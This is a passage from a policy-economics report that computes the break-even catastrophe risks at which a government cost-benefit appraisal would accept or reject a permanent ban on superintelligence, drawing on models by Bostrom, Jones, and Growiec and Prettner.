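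The formula gives 61% at a discount rate of 1.5%, 54% at 2%, 44% at 3% and 26% at 7%. Bostrom's tables cover only seven levels of risk, but they fit the formula. At a 3% rate and with no prospect of making superintelligence safer, the best option in the tables is to launch if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

The threshold falls so far because discounting removes most of the value of the extra years. At 3%, an expected 1,400 years count as 32.6, and even living forever would count as only 33.3. The 40 years expected under the ban count as 18.2. A successful launch therefore offers 35 times as many years as the ban but less than twice as much discounted life. The 1,400-year figure, which can seem arbitrary, also hardly affects a discounted appraisal. If superintelligence made people immortal, the break-even risk at 3% would rise only from 44% to 45%.

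Discounting lowers the threshold for a gain of 20 years in the same proportion. With 60 years left instead of 40, the formula gives a threshold of 21% at a discount rate of 1.5%, 15% at 3% and 9% at 7%.

### When people would die under the ban

The formula assumes that everyone under the ban has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. This is convenient but unrealistic. It implies that about 22% of people would die within ten years, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect 6.45% of Americans to die in the next decade from causes other than a global catastrophe. It also implies that about 8% would still be alive after a century, when almost everyone now living will be dead.

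The assumed timing of deaths matters only because of discounting, since average remaining life is 40 years either way. A constant death rate puts many of the years that people would live under the ban in the distant future, where they count for little, which makes the ban look worse than it is. The opposite extreme is to assume that everyone lives exactly 40 more years. All the years under the ban then come fairly soon, and at a 3% discount rate they count as 23.3 years, compared with 18.2 under a constant death rate.

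Real populations lie between the two. Most people die in old age, which is closer to the second pattern, but the remaining years vary widely because a population contains both infants and 90-year-olds. We can model this simply by assuming that everyone dies at 80 and that ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, which again gives an average of 40 years left.

| Pattern of death under the ban | 0% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
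|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same death rate at every age | 97% | 61% | 54% | 44% | 26% |
| Everyone dies at 80, ages range evenly | 97% | 56% | 48% | 36% | 17% |
| Everyone has exactly 40 years left | 97% | 53% | 43% | 28% | 5% |

The columns give the discount rate on life-years, and the entries are break-even risks for immediate rejuvenation. In the middle row, 12.5% of people die within ten years, still about twice Shulman and Thornley's figure. The United States therefore probably falls between the lower two rows. An agency would take the chance of dying at each age from a life table and weight it by the number of people of that age.

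HHS has already done part of that calculation for its average person, who is 40 and has 40.7 years left to live. Its discounted totals imply a break-even risk of about 30% at a 3% discount rate and roughly 5% at a 7% rate, depending slightly on how the analyst compounds the rate. Both figures are close to those in the bottom row, as expected for someone in middle age.

Which column applies depends on how the agency values future lives. If the VSL grows at the 1.1% a year that HHS assumes, discount rates of 3% and 7% on money become about 1.9% and 5.8% on life-years. The middle pattern then gives break-even risks of 50% and 20%. The British rate of 1.5% for health effects gives 56%. AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, and their mean was about 18%. So a government that used any of these rates, took either estimate as *p*, and expected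 immediate rejuvenation would reject a permanent ban, though only narrowly if it used the 5.8% rate and the mean estimate.

### Cures that come late or not at all

The go/no-go model allows no time between the arrival of superintelligence and rejuvenation, which is hard to justify. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the whole world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it would still have to persuade regulators, build factories and test drugs in human bodies, which respond slowly.

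If rejuvenation arrives 20 years after the launch and the death rate is a constant 2.5%, 61% of people live to see it. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit that begins in 20 years counts for 55% of its full value. Multiplying the two leaves a third of the original gain, which lowers the break-even risk from 44% to 21%.

Superintelligence might also kill nobody but never produce rejuvenation. Ageing may be too hard to reverse in people who are already old, or governments may forbid the treatment. If there is a 50% chance of getting it, *G* becomes the average of life with rejuvenation and life under the ban. *G* is the same if the treatment is certain to arrive but reaches only half the population.

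| What happens if there is no catastrophe | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejuvenation at once | 61% | 54% | 44% | 26% |
| Rejuvenation after 20 years | 41% | 32% | 21% | 5% |
| Even chance of rejuvenation at once | 44% | 37% | 28% | 15% |
| Even chance of rejuvenation after 20 years | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3% |

All four rows use the constant death rate. With the more realistic spread of ages, the last three entries in the 3% column become 23%, 22% and 13%, so these doubts about the cure matter more than the choice of mortality pattern.

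Both doubts lower the threshold more at higher discount rates, especially the delay. At 7%, waiting 20 years lowers it by four-fifths, while an even chance lowers it by less than half. With no discounting, the threshold is still 95% with the delay and 94% with the even chance, because even a small probability of 1,400 years of life outweighs 40.

The last row is probably closer to how a cautious agency would describe the prospect, though nobody has evidence for either the 20 years or the even chance. At a 3% discount rate, its threshold is 12%, close to the researchers' median. Two agencies with the same estimate of *p* and the same discount rate could disagree about the ban just because one was more optimistic about medicine.

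### Medical progress under the ban

The 40 years under the ban are uncertain too. Bostrom bases this figure on current life expectancy, but medicine will improve even without superintelligence. If gradual progress raised the average to 60 years, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 34%, and at 80 years it would be 28%.

A breakthrough against ageing would lower the break-even risk more. If medicine under the ban eventually achieves everything that superintelligence would have achieved at once, but takes *T* years, the ban only delays those gains. The break-even risk is then the original one multiplied by 1 − *e*^(−(*m*₀ + *r*)*T*).

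| Years until medicine under the ban catches up | 0% | 1.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 50 | 69% | 52% | 41% |
| 100 | 89% | 60% | 44% |
| Never | 97% | 61% | 44% |

The undiscounted results in the first column change most. Without discounting, an appraisal would justify accepting almost any risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is the only route to a very long life. If another route opens in 20 years, most people now alive will live to use it, and a 40% risk is too high. At a 3% discount rate, a breakthrough 50 years away makes little difference because most of its value lies so far in the future.

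If both routes are slow, the break-even risk drops further. At a 3% discount rate, it is 14% if rejuvenation would arrive 20 years after a launch and is 40 years away under the ban.

Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, or even the prospect of one, would justify launching much later. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades off, and he runs a scenario in which the death rate before launch drops to 1 in 1,400. But he doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is. That may be excusable for his main question, when to launch, because most of the delays he recommends are short. A permanent ban, however, would last through all the decades in which medicine might succeed, so an appraisal of one needs an explicit forecast of medical progress.

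That forecast depends on what the ban prohibits. Suppose biologists could defeat ageing in 20 years with the help of narrow AI, but would need 50 without it. At a 3% discount rate, a ban that left narrow AI alone would be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe were above 29%. For a ban that also stopped research on algorithms and limited computing power, the risk would have to be above 41%. The wider ban might still be the better policy if the narrower one were easy to evade, since a ban that fails to stop superintelligence removes none of the danger.

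### Counting deaths instead of years

Most agencies price deaths rather than life-years. The two methods give the same break-even risk as long as the analyst counts and discounts every death, whenever it occurs, and applies the same VSL at every age. Under those conditions, using life-years does not make building superintelligence look better.

Take a person who dies *T* years from now. Discounted to today, the death counts as *e*^(−*rT*) of a death. The years lived before it count as (1 − *e*^(−*rT*))/*r*. The first number is therefore always 1 minus *r* times the second, and the same holds for averages over a whole population:

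discounted deaths = 1 − *r* × discounted life-years.

Under the ban, discounted deaths per person are 1 − *rB*, where *B* is the discounted number of years of life. If a launch goes well, they are 1 − *rG*, and in a catastrophe they are 1, because everyone dies immediately. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, average discounted deaths per person from building are 1 − (1 − *p*)*rG*. This equals 1 − *rB* exactly when (1 − *p*) × *G* = *B*, which is also the condition for breaking even in life-years.

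The equation also gives the value of a year of life for an agency that prices only deaths. Postponing a death by a year saves a year's interest on the VSL, so the year is worth *r* × VSL, or $423,000 if *r* is 3% and the VSL is $14.1 million. HHS's figure is $611,000 because HHS spreads the VSL over the years an average person has left, while in the equation it is spread over an endless life. The difference cancels out here and would matter only if the appraisal compared years of life with money.

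Counting all deaths, rather than only those a ban would prevent, favours building superintelligence. At a catastrophe risk of 10%, the ban prevents 33 million expected American deaths, worth $389 trillion at $11.8 million each. But all 330 million Americans would still eventually die under the ban. With a constant death rate and 3% discounting, their deaths are equivalent to 150 million deaths today. Building superintelligence would result in the 33 million expected deaths from catastrophe and, after discounting, about 7 million more from ordinary causes over the following centuries. That is 110 million fewer deaths than under the ban, a benefit of about $1,300 trillion.

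That total assumes immediate rejuvenation. With an even chance of getting it after 20 years, the advantage of building shrinks to about $39 trillion, and it disappears if the catastrophe risk is 12%. The calculation still includes every death in both worlds, and only the forecast about medicine has changed.

The two methods give different results if the discount rate on lives is zero. Everyone dies exactly once, so an undiscounted count of deaths is 330 million whatever the government does, and a death this year counts the same as one in 1,400 years. Counting life-years captures the difference, so an agency whose VSL grows as fast as its discount rate on money has to use life-years.

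### Whether later years are worth less

So far this report has followed official practice and valued a thousand extra years, apart from discounting, at a thousand times one extra year. But many people probably value the ten years after their seventieth birthday more than the ten years after their thousandth, and would be reluctant to risk the first for a chance at the second.

Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function, in which a life containing *x* discounted years, adjusted for quality, is worth

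*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*).

The coefficient *γ* measures how quickly additional years lose value. When *γ* is 0, every year counts equally. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value for years of life, with a range from 0.15 to 0.35, based on studies in health economics. Economists use the same function for money, usually with a much larger coefficient.

He finds that this makes waiting more attractive but does not change the overall picture. In his tables, diminishing value does not change the choice between launching at once and never launching at any of the seven risk levels when life after superintelligence is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%. That is partly because the levels are far apart. With *γ* in the model, the break-even risk becomes 1 − (*B*/*G*)^(1 − *γ*). In this example it falls from 72% to 61%, which keeps it between the 50% and 80% levels. If life is longer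 but no better, it falls from 44% to 35%. With no discounting, it falls only from 97% to 93%.

The studies behind these coefficients used questions about lives of ordinary length, and it is unclear whether their results apply to 1,400 years. The coefficients may also understate how much people dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. With *γ* = 0.26, a person who does not discount would refuse that coin flip but accept up to a 40% chance of death for the same doubling. With discounting at 3%, the limit is 17%. Both limits seem far higher than most people would tolerate.

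The same function gives the catastrophe risk that more cautious people would accept from superintelligence. Someone who would run at most a 10% risk of immediate death to double a remaining 40 years would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 42% in exchange for 1,400 years of life, or 21% with discounting at 3%. Someone who would run at most a 1% risk for the same doubling would accept only 5%, or 2% with discounting. The result therefore depends heavily on a preference that nobody has measured well. If the second person is typical, a ban's benefits exceed its costs for most of the catastrophe risks that experts consider plausible.

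In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 people would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks most people would find the question crazy and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but an appraisal is supposed to reflect what people want, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from people's reactions to risks of around 1 in 10,000. Economists have no comparable evidence on what people would accept when the risk is 1 in 10.

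Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring unanimous agreement would be too much, since it would amount to a prohibition, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, lets gains to some people outweigh losses to others whether or not the losers agree. A permanent ban would raise the problem of consent too, because it would decide for people who are already dying and would rather risk superintelligence.

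### Killing most people to prolong a few lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A critic of the paper pointed out that the model would then be just as favourable to a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years as to one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would call the first launch monstrous, yet it seems better than the second, since it leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild. If the first is unacceptable, the critic argued, the second must be too.

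Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The go/no-go model shows only that developing superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. It leaves out how gains and losses are distributed and whether later years are worth less, so he went on to build more complicated models. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match. Egalitarians also have a reason to find such a lottery worse, because although everyone has the same chance, some people die while others live for centuries.

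The reply clarifies the model's purpose, but the difficulty remains because the more complicated models have the same property at lower risks. A model with a break-even risk of 44% treats a 44% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 44% of people, chosen at random.

The objection is harder for a government appraisal to answer than it was for Bostrom, who can say that life expectancy is only one consideration among several. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the VSL, so it has to treat exposing everyone to a risk of death as equal to knowing that the same share of people will die. Agencies rarely notice, because at a risk of 1 in 100,000 there is little practical difference between the two cases. At 20% or 40% the difference is enormous. An official who thinks it matters will have to argue from ethics, which EPA tells decision-makers to consider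 alongside the totals.

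## Pricing the income a ban would forgo

Counting life-years leaves out how well people would live in them. Superintelligence might make everyone much richer, and a ban would forgo that income. An agency would normally forecast the lost income, discount it and add it to the ban's costs in dollars. This method doesn't work for gains this large. If superintelligence made incomes grow by 10% a year indefinitely, they would grow faster than a discount rate of 3% or 7%, so the forgone income would have an infinite present value. A ban would then fail the cost-benefit test at any catastrophe risk short of certainty.

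Treating every extra dollar as equally valuable is a mistake, because an extra $1,000 matters a great deal to someone who can barely pay the rent and very little to a millionaire. Official discount rates allow for this, but only at ordinary rates of growth. The Green Book's allowance of 2% assumes that incomes rise by 2% a year. If they rose by 10%, the same reasoning would give an allowance of 10%.

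Economists use the risk-aversion coefficient, *γ*, to describe how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. For someone who consumes *c*, that value is proportional to *c*^(−*γ*). Doubling a person's consumption therefore cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. Bostrom's coefficient of 0.26 applied to years of life, not money.

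### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by *g*, which he sets at 10%, and carries a chance *δ* of extinction. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year. The only decision is how many years' worth of AI to use.

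The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones spreads a VSL of $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which values each year at $250,000. That is about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. Let *v* be this ratio.

Using the AI for one more year gives everyone an extra 10% of consumption in every later year. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing those years altogether, and each of them is worth *v* years of consumption, so the expected loss is *δ* × *v*. The extra year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, and people should stop when

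*v* = *g*/*δ*.

The rule does not include population size or the discount rate, because they scale the gain and the loss equally. As people get richer, they have less use for more money and more to lose by dying, so *v* rises and the AI does not run forever.

At a yearly risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should use the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How much growth that takes depends on *γ*.

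| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption rises to | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With *γ* = 1, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise *v* by four units. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With *γ* = 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough.

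At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once for all three values of *γ*. The dividing line is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. With *γ* = 1, humanity takes a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is assumed to be 1%, and no chance if it is assumed to be 2%.

The rule assumes that people can switch the AI off after four and a half years and keep the gains. That may not be possible with superintelligence, which is one reason people want to ban it. A single gamble, in which everyone either dies at the start or enjoys the gains permanently, better represents the choice of whether to impose a permanent ban.

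### The ceiling on income gains

For that gamble we need the wellbeing that people get from each level of consumption. Jones uses

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

where today's consumption is 1 and death has a value of zero. He chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. With *γ* = 2, yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 units today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it never exceeds 7 however rich people become.

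The break-even formula then gives the maximum risk that income can justify. If *B* is 6 and *G* is at most 7, that maximum is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With *γ* = 3, wellbeing can rise only to 6.5, and the maximum risk is 8%. For any *γ* above 1, the maximum risk is 1/(1 + (*γ* − 1) × *v*). The table applies the same calculation to smaller gains, assuming they arrive at once and incomes would otherwise not change.

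| Consumption rises to | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 1.5 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 14% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 60% | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times | 94% | 43% | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

In the column for *γ* = 0, the analyst simply adds up dollars, and a hundredfold rise in consumption would justify a 94% risk of killing everyone. With *γ* = 2, people get half of the maximum possible benefit from the first doubling of consumption and nine-tenths of it from a tenfold rise, so superintelligence would benefit them only slightly more by making them a thousand times richer than by making them ten times richer.

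The ceiling also depends on the price of a life-year, which cancelled out when the appraisal counted only years. HHS's $611,000 is about ten times what the average American now consumes in a year, which puts the ceiling at 9% for *γ* = 2 and 5% for *γ* = 3. The British £70,000 is only about three and a half times annual British consumption per person, which puts the ceiling at 22% for *γ* = 2. Because the British government puts a lower price on a life-year relative to consumption, it should accept a greater risk to lives in exchange for higher income.

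Jones points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the risk. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited consumption, but someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 7%. All these figures assume that everyone gets richer in the same proportion. If the owners of AI companies received most of the new income, the benefit to everyone else would be smaller and the break-even risk lower.

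### What is known about *γ*

There is a ceiling only if *γ* is above 1. Economists estimate *γ* from decisions such as how much people save or work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2, which they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. They say most of the studies they cite put *γ* above 1, and they prefer 1.5. The blogger harsimony (2024) also gives a figure of around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, but without a source. Jones favours values above 1 partly because, if *γ* is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. His objection is a reason to distrust the formula at *γ* = 1, but it is not an estimate of *γ* from observed decisions.

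Official practice points to lower values of *γ*. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to earnings. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by *γ* + 1/*v* per cent. HHS's assumption sets that increase at 1%, so *γ* is about 0.83 when *v* is 6. Wellbeing then has no ceiling, and a hundredfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of 54%. The Green Book's 2% for rising incomes corresponds to a *γ* of 1. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4, now revoked, suggested 1.4 to agencies that wanted to weight gains by income, which would cap the justified risk at 29%.

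So an agency that followed its own manuals would value the lost income much more highly than Jones does. But officials chose these conventions for incomes that grow by 1% or 2% a year, not for a hundredfold increase. The academic estimates have the same weakness. Growiec and Prettner add that many of the studies measure a person's willingness to shift spending from one year to another, which may reveal little about humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

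The economist Philip Trammell doubts that today's behaviour can reveal a ceiling. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines economists in the Mongol Golden Horde, where the only consumer good is the horse. They would probably find that wellbeing levels off as people get more horses, and they would be wrong about what later goods could add. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he argues that standard models arbitrarily understate the benefits of growth because they ignore new products.

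This is a serious objection to the 14%. If new goods raised the maximum value of a year from 7 units to 10, the ceiling would be 40%. But people would keep inventing things under a ban, so only the inventions that the ban would prevent or long delay count as a cost.

### Growth under the ban

Incomes would also keep rising under a ban, which reduces the risk worth taking. In a second model, Jones assumes consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. The average person would then be twice as rich in 35 years, which with *γ* = 2 would close half the gap between 6 units and 7. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying. On these assumptions, the highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption falls from 14% to 7.1% with *γ* = 2, and from 8% to 2.6% with *γ* = 3.

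*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024), a commentary for effective altruists on Jones's paper, makes a similar correction to the first model. It lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. With *γ* just above 1, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At a lower discount rate, people should never switch the AI on.

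Two changes explain this result. The AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, because 2 would have happened anyway, and extinction also destroys the growth that people would have had without AI. If *γ* is exactly 1 and *r* is the discount rate on wellbeing, the stopping rule becomes

*v* + 0.02/*r* = 0.08/*δ*.

At a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 8. With *r* at 5%, people should stop using the AI after 16 years, when *v* has risen from 6 to 7.6. With *r* at 1%, the left-hand side is 8 at the start, so they should stop immediately. Under the equivalent calculation for *γ* = 2, people should not use the AI at all unless *r* is above 7%.

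Houlden also considers a temporary ban. He supposes that AI would bring 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause would let researchers cut the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause's effect on the total value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause increases that value only if *γ* is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. With a high *γ*, people should use the AI so briefly, if at all, that they gain little from making it slightly safer. In 2025, Houlden reported an error in his calculation of the best length for a pause. With his corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases.

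### A threshold of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower threshold than Jones, although they assume faster growth. In their main scenario, the economy grows by 30% a year once AI has taken over the important decisions, compared with 1.75% if it never does. With a 3% discount rate and *γ* = 1.5, a planner acting for everyone should accept a one-off extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. Jones does not report results for *γ* = 1.5, but his second model gives thresholds of 10% for growth of 10% a year and 17% for unlimited consumption.

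The difference comes from how they value life. Jones sets his constant so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that level. Their thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That figure looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. With *γ* = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's $40,000 a year. That is about 28 times HHS's value.

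If we value a year of life at six years of consumption and leave the rest of their model unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.28% to 16%.

| *γ* | Growiec and Prettner's threshold | With a life-year worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner are right that the answer is very sensitive to *γ*, since the corrected figures still fall steeply as it rises. But their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on a price of life that no government uses. The 16% threshold lies between the median (10%) and the mean (18%) of the AI researchers' risk estimates.

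The same correction changes their results for a catastrophe that comes later. In their main scenario, the planner should accept AI that is certain to kill everyone if it takes at least 196 years to do so. At Jones's price of life, 63 years would be enough. At a 3% discount rate, the whole future after year 63 has only 15% of the weight it would have if it began today, and the planner would trade it for six decades of very fast growth. Many people would reject that trade, mostly because of the people who would be alive to be killed when the growth ended.

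### When AI also lowers death rates

These thresholds exclude the benefit of longer lives. In his second model, Jones also assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting. The row for *γ* = 1.5 applies his formula to a value he does not report.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the deaths |
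|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* = 2, halving the death rate raises the threshold for 10% growth from about 5% to 29%, while going from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds only 2 percentage points. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. More money can add at most one unit of wellbeing to the six that someone already gets from a year of life, whereas an extra year adds at least six.

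When consumption becomes unlimited immediately, the risk that both benefits together would justify comes from multiplying the survival chances that each would justify alone. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which would justify a 25% risk, or a 75% chance of survival. Unlimited consumption with *γ* = 2 would justify a 7.1% risk, or a 92.9% chance of survival. Multiplying the two survival chances gives 69.6%, which leaves the 30.4% risk shown in the table.

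An analyst can add income to the life-year thresholds in the same way. With immediate rejuvenation, a constant death rate of 2.5% and a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk was 44%. Unlimited consumption raises that only to 50% if *γ* is 2 and incomes would grow by 2% a year under the ban. With an even chance of rejuvenation after 20 years, unlimited consumption raises the break-even risk from 12% to 21%. So income matters most when the medical benefits are doubtful, and an appraisal that expected a quick cure for ageing could leave income out without changing the result much.

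Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. Jones lowers his net discount rate, before mortality, from 1% to −0.45%. With *γ* = 2 and no change in mortality, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

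The 91% figure depends on whose wellbeing is counted. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster when fewer people die, and his total includes everyone born later. In a simpler example without discounting, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population then doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing should accept a 50% risk of extinction. harsimony gets a similar figure, 52%, by assuming AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, the acceptable risk falls to between 8% and 36%, depending on how quickly that weight declines.

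## Whose interests enter the sum

The break-even risks so far are for an average person, so an agency first has to decide whom to include in the average. The examples below use the same simple population as before, in which everyone dies at 80 and ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, and they discount life-years at 3%. For this population, immediate rejuvenation justifies a catastrophe risk of up to 36%.

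### Citizens and foreigners

Circular A-4 directs American agencies to leave foreigners out of the main total. Doing so removes about 96% of both the deaths a ban would prevent and the years of life it would forgo. *B* and *G* shrink in the same proportion, so the break-even risk does not change.

This holds only if citizens share the danger and the benefits equally with everyone else. Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits could easily reach some countries first. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but he sets the question aside. Suppose Americans got rejuvenation at once and everyone else got it 20 years later. The highest acceptable risk would be 36% if the appraisal counted only Americans, and 23% if it counted the whole world. At a risk of 30%, the US government would find superintelligence worth building, although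 the rest of humanity would on average lose years of life.

The number of people counted also affects how much the cost of enforcement matters, because that cost stays the same when an agency leaves out foreigners. Enforcement raises the break-even risk by the present value of its cost divided by the total value of the counted people's lives after a successful launch. At HHS's $611,000 per life-year, that total is about $6,600 trillion for 330 million Americans. If enforcement cost $100 billion a year forever, its present value would be $3.3 trillion, and the break-even risk would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. If a country of 5 million people paid the same bill alone, its break-even risk would rise by about 3 percentage points.

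By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. They also see a case for counting foreigners' interests directly. As a precedent, they cite the Biden administration's estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions, which included damage abroad.

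### People not yet born

American agencies count effects on people born after they issue a rule, as well as on people already alive. In an appraisal that runs to 2050, they count a death prevented in 2045 whether the person was born in 1970 or 2040, and discount it like any other effect in that year. Shulman and Thornley also count future citizens. They estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, and the rest to children born in between. Leaving those children out would cut their lowest estimate of the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than the measures would cost.

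Including children born before a launch makes little difference to the case for a ban either. If the launch is ten years away, counting only people alive today gives a break-even risk of 40%. Adding the children born in the meantime lowers it to 36%, because children have the most to lose.

People who would be born after the launch matter much more. A catastrophe would prevent them from ever existing, so a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist anyway, leaves them out. An agency could instead add up the years that citizens live, whoever lives them, and discount each year by its date. Under the ban, births replace deaths and the population stays constant. If births also just replaced deaths after a successful launch, the population would be the same size, with far fewer births and deaths. Each person would live for centuries, but the total number of citizen-years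 would not change, so *B* would equal *G* and the break-even risk would be zero.

Only better lives could then justify any risk.

| What a successful launch brings | Only people alive at the launch count | Every citizen-year counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Rejuvenation | 36% | 0% |
| Rejuvenation and perfect health | 46% | 15% |
| Rejuvenation and unlimited consumption | 43% | 9% |
| All three | 52% | 22% |

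Perfect health here means a rise from 0.85 to 1 on the scale health economists use. The consumption figures assume that *γ* is 2, that a life-year is worth six years of consumption, and that incomes would grow by 2% a year under the ban. At the AI researchers' mean risk estimate of about 18%, every row in the first column favours building superintelligence, but only the last row in the second column does.

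The choice of VSL matters much less than whether every citizen-year is counted, even in an appraisal that counts income. Raising the VSL from the bottom to the top of HHS's range, more than a threefold increase, lowers the threshold for rejuvenation with unlimited consumption from 45% to 39%. Counting every citizen-year lowers it from 43% to 9%.

The zero in the table depends on an assumption about births that may be wrong. If annual births stayed the same as under the ban, population growth would raise the break-even risk for rejuvenation alone to 28%, but the American population would head towards 5.8 billion. The break-even risk is probably between zero and 28%, depending on how many children people would want if they expected to live for 1,400 years.

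Treating citizen-years as interchangeable also faces a strong objection. It implies that a disease that killed everyone at 60 would do no net harm if enough extra children made up the lost years. Agencies do not count births as offsetting deaths when they analyze soot.

Counting deaths instead of years does not avoid the problem. If an agency added the discounted deaths of everyone born after the launch to those of people alive at the time, the break-even risk would rise slightly, from 36% to 40%, because people who are never born because of extinction never die. An agency that wants to include later generations therefore has to count the years they would live. Even then, an ordinary discount rate gives those generations modest weight compared with the weight longtermists give to vast future populations.

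### Who gains among people now alive

An average also hides large differences between people. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. In exchange for immediate rejuvenation, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a catastrophe risk of up to 73%, compared with up to 28% for someone with 40 years left and 10% for someone with 70. At a risk of 20%, the ban would leave everyone under about 29 better off and everyone older worse off.

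The total can favour building superintelligence even when most people would lose from it, because old people stand to gain so much. The median person has 40 years left to live and would gain from building only if the risk were below 28%, but the total favours building up to a risk of 36%. At a risk of 32%, cost-benefit analysis would reject a ban that would benefit about 55% of the population, including many children, who cannot vote.

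Slow cures would reverse the oldest people's position. If rejuvenation took 20 years to arrive, anyone with less than 20 years left would die before it came, so they should accept no risk for it.

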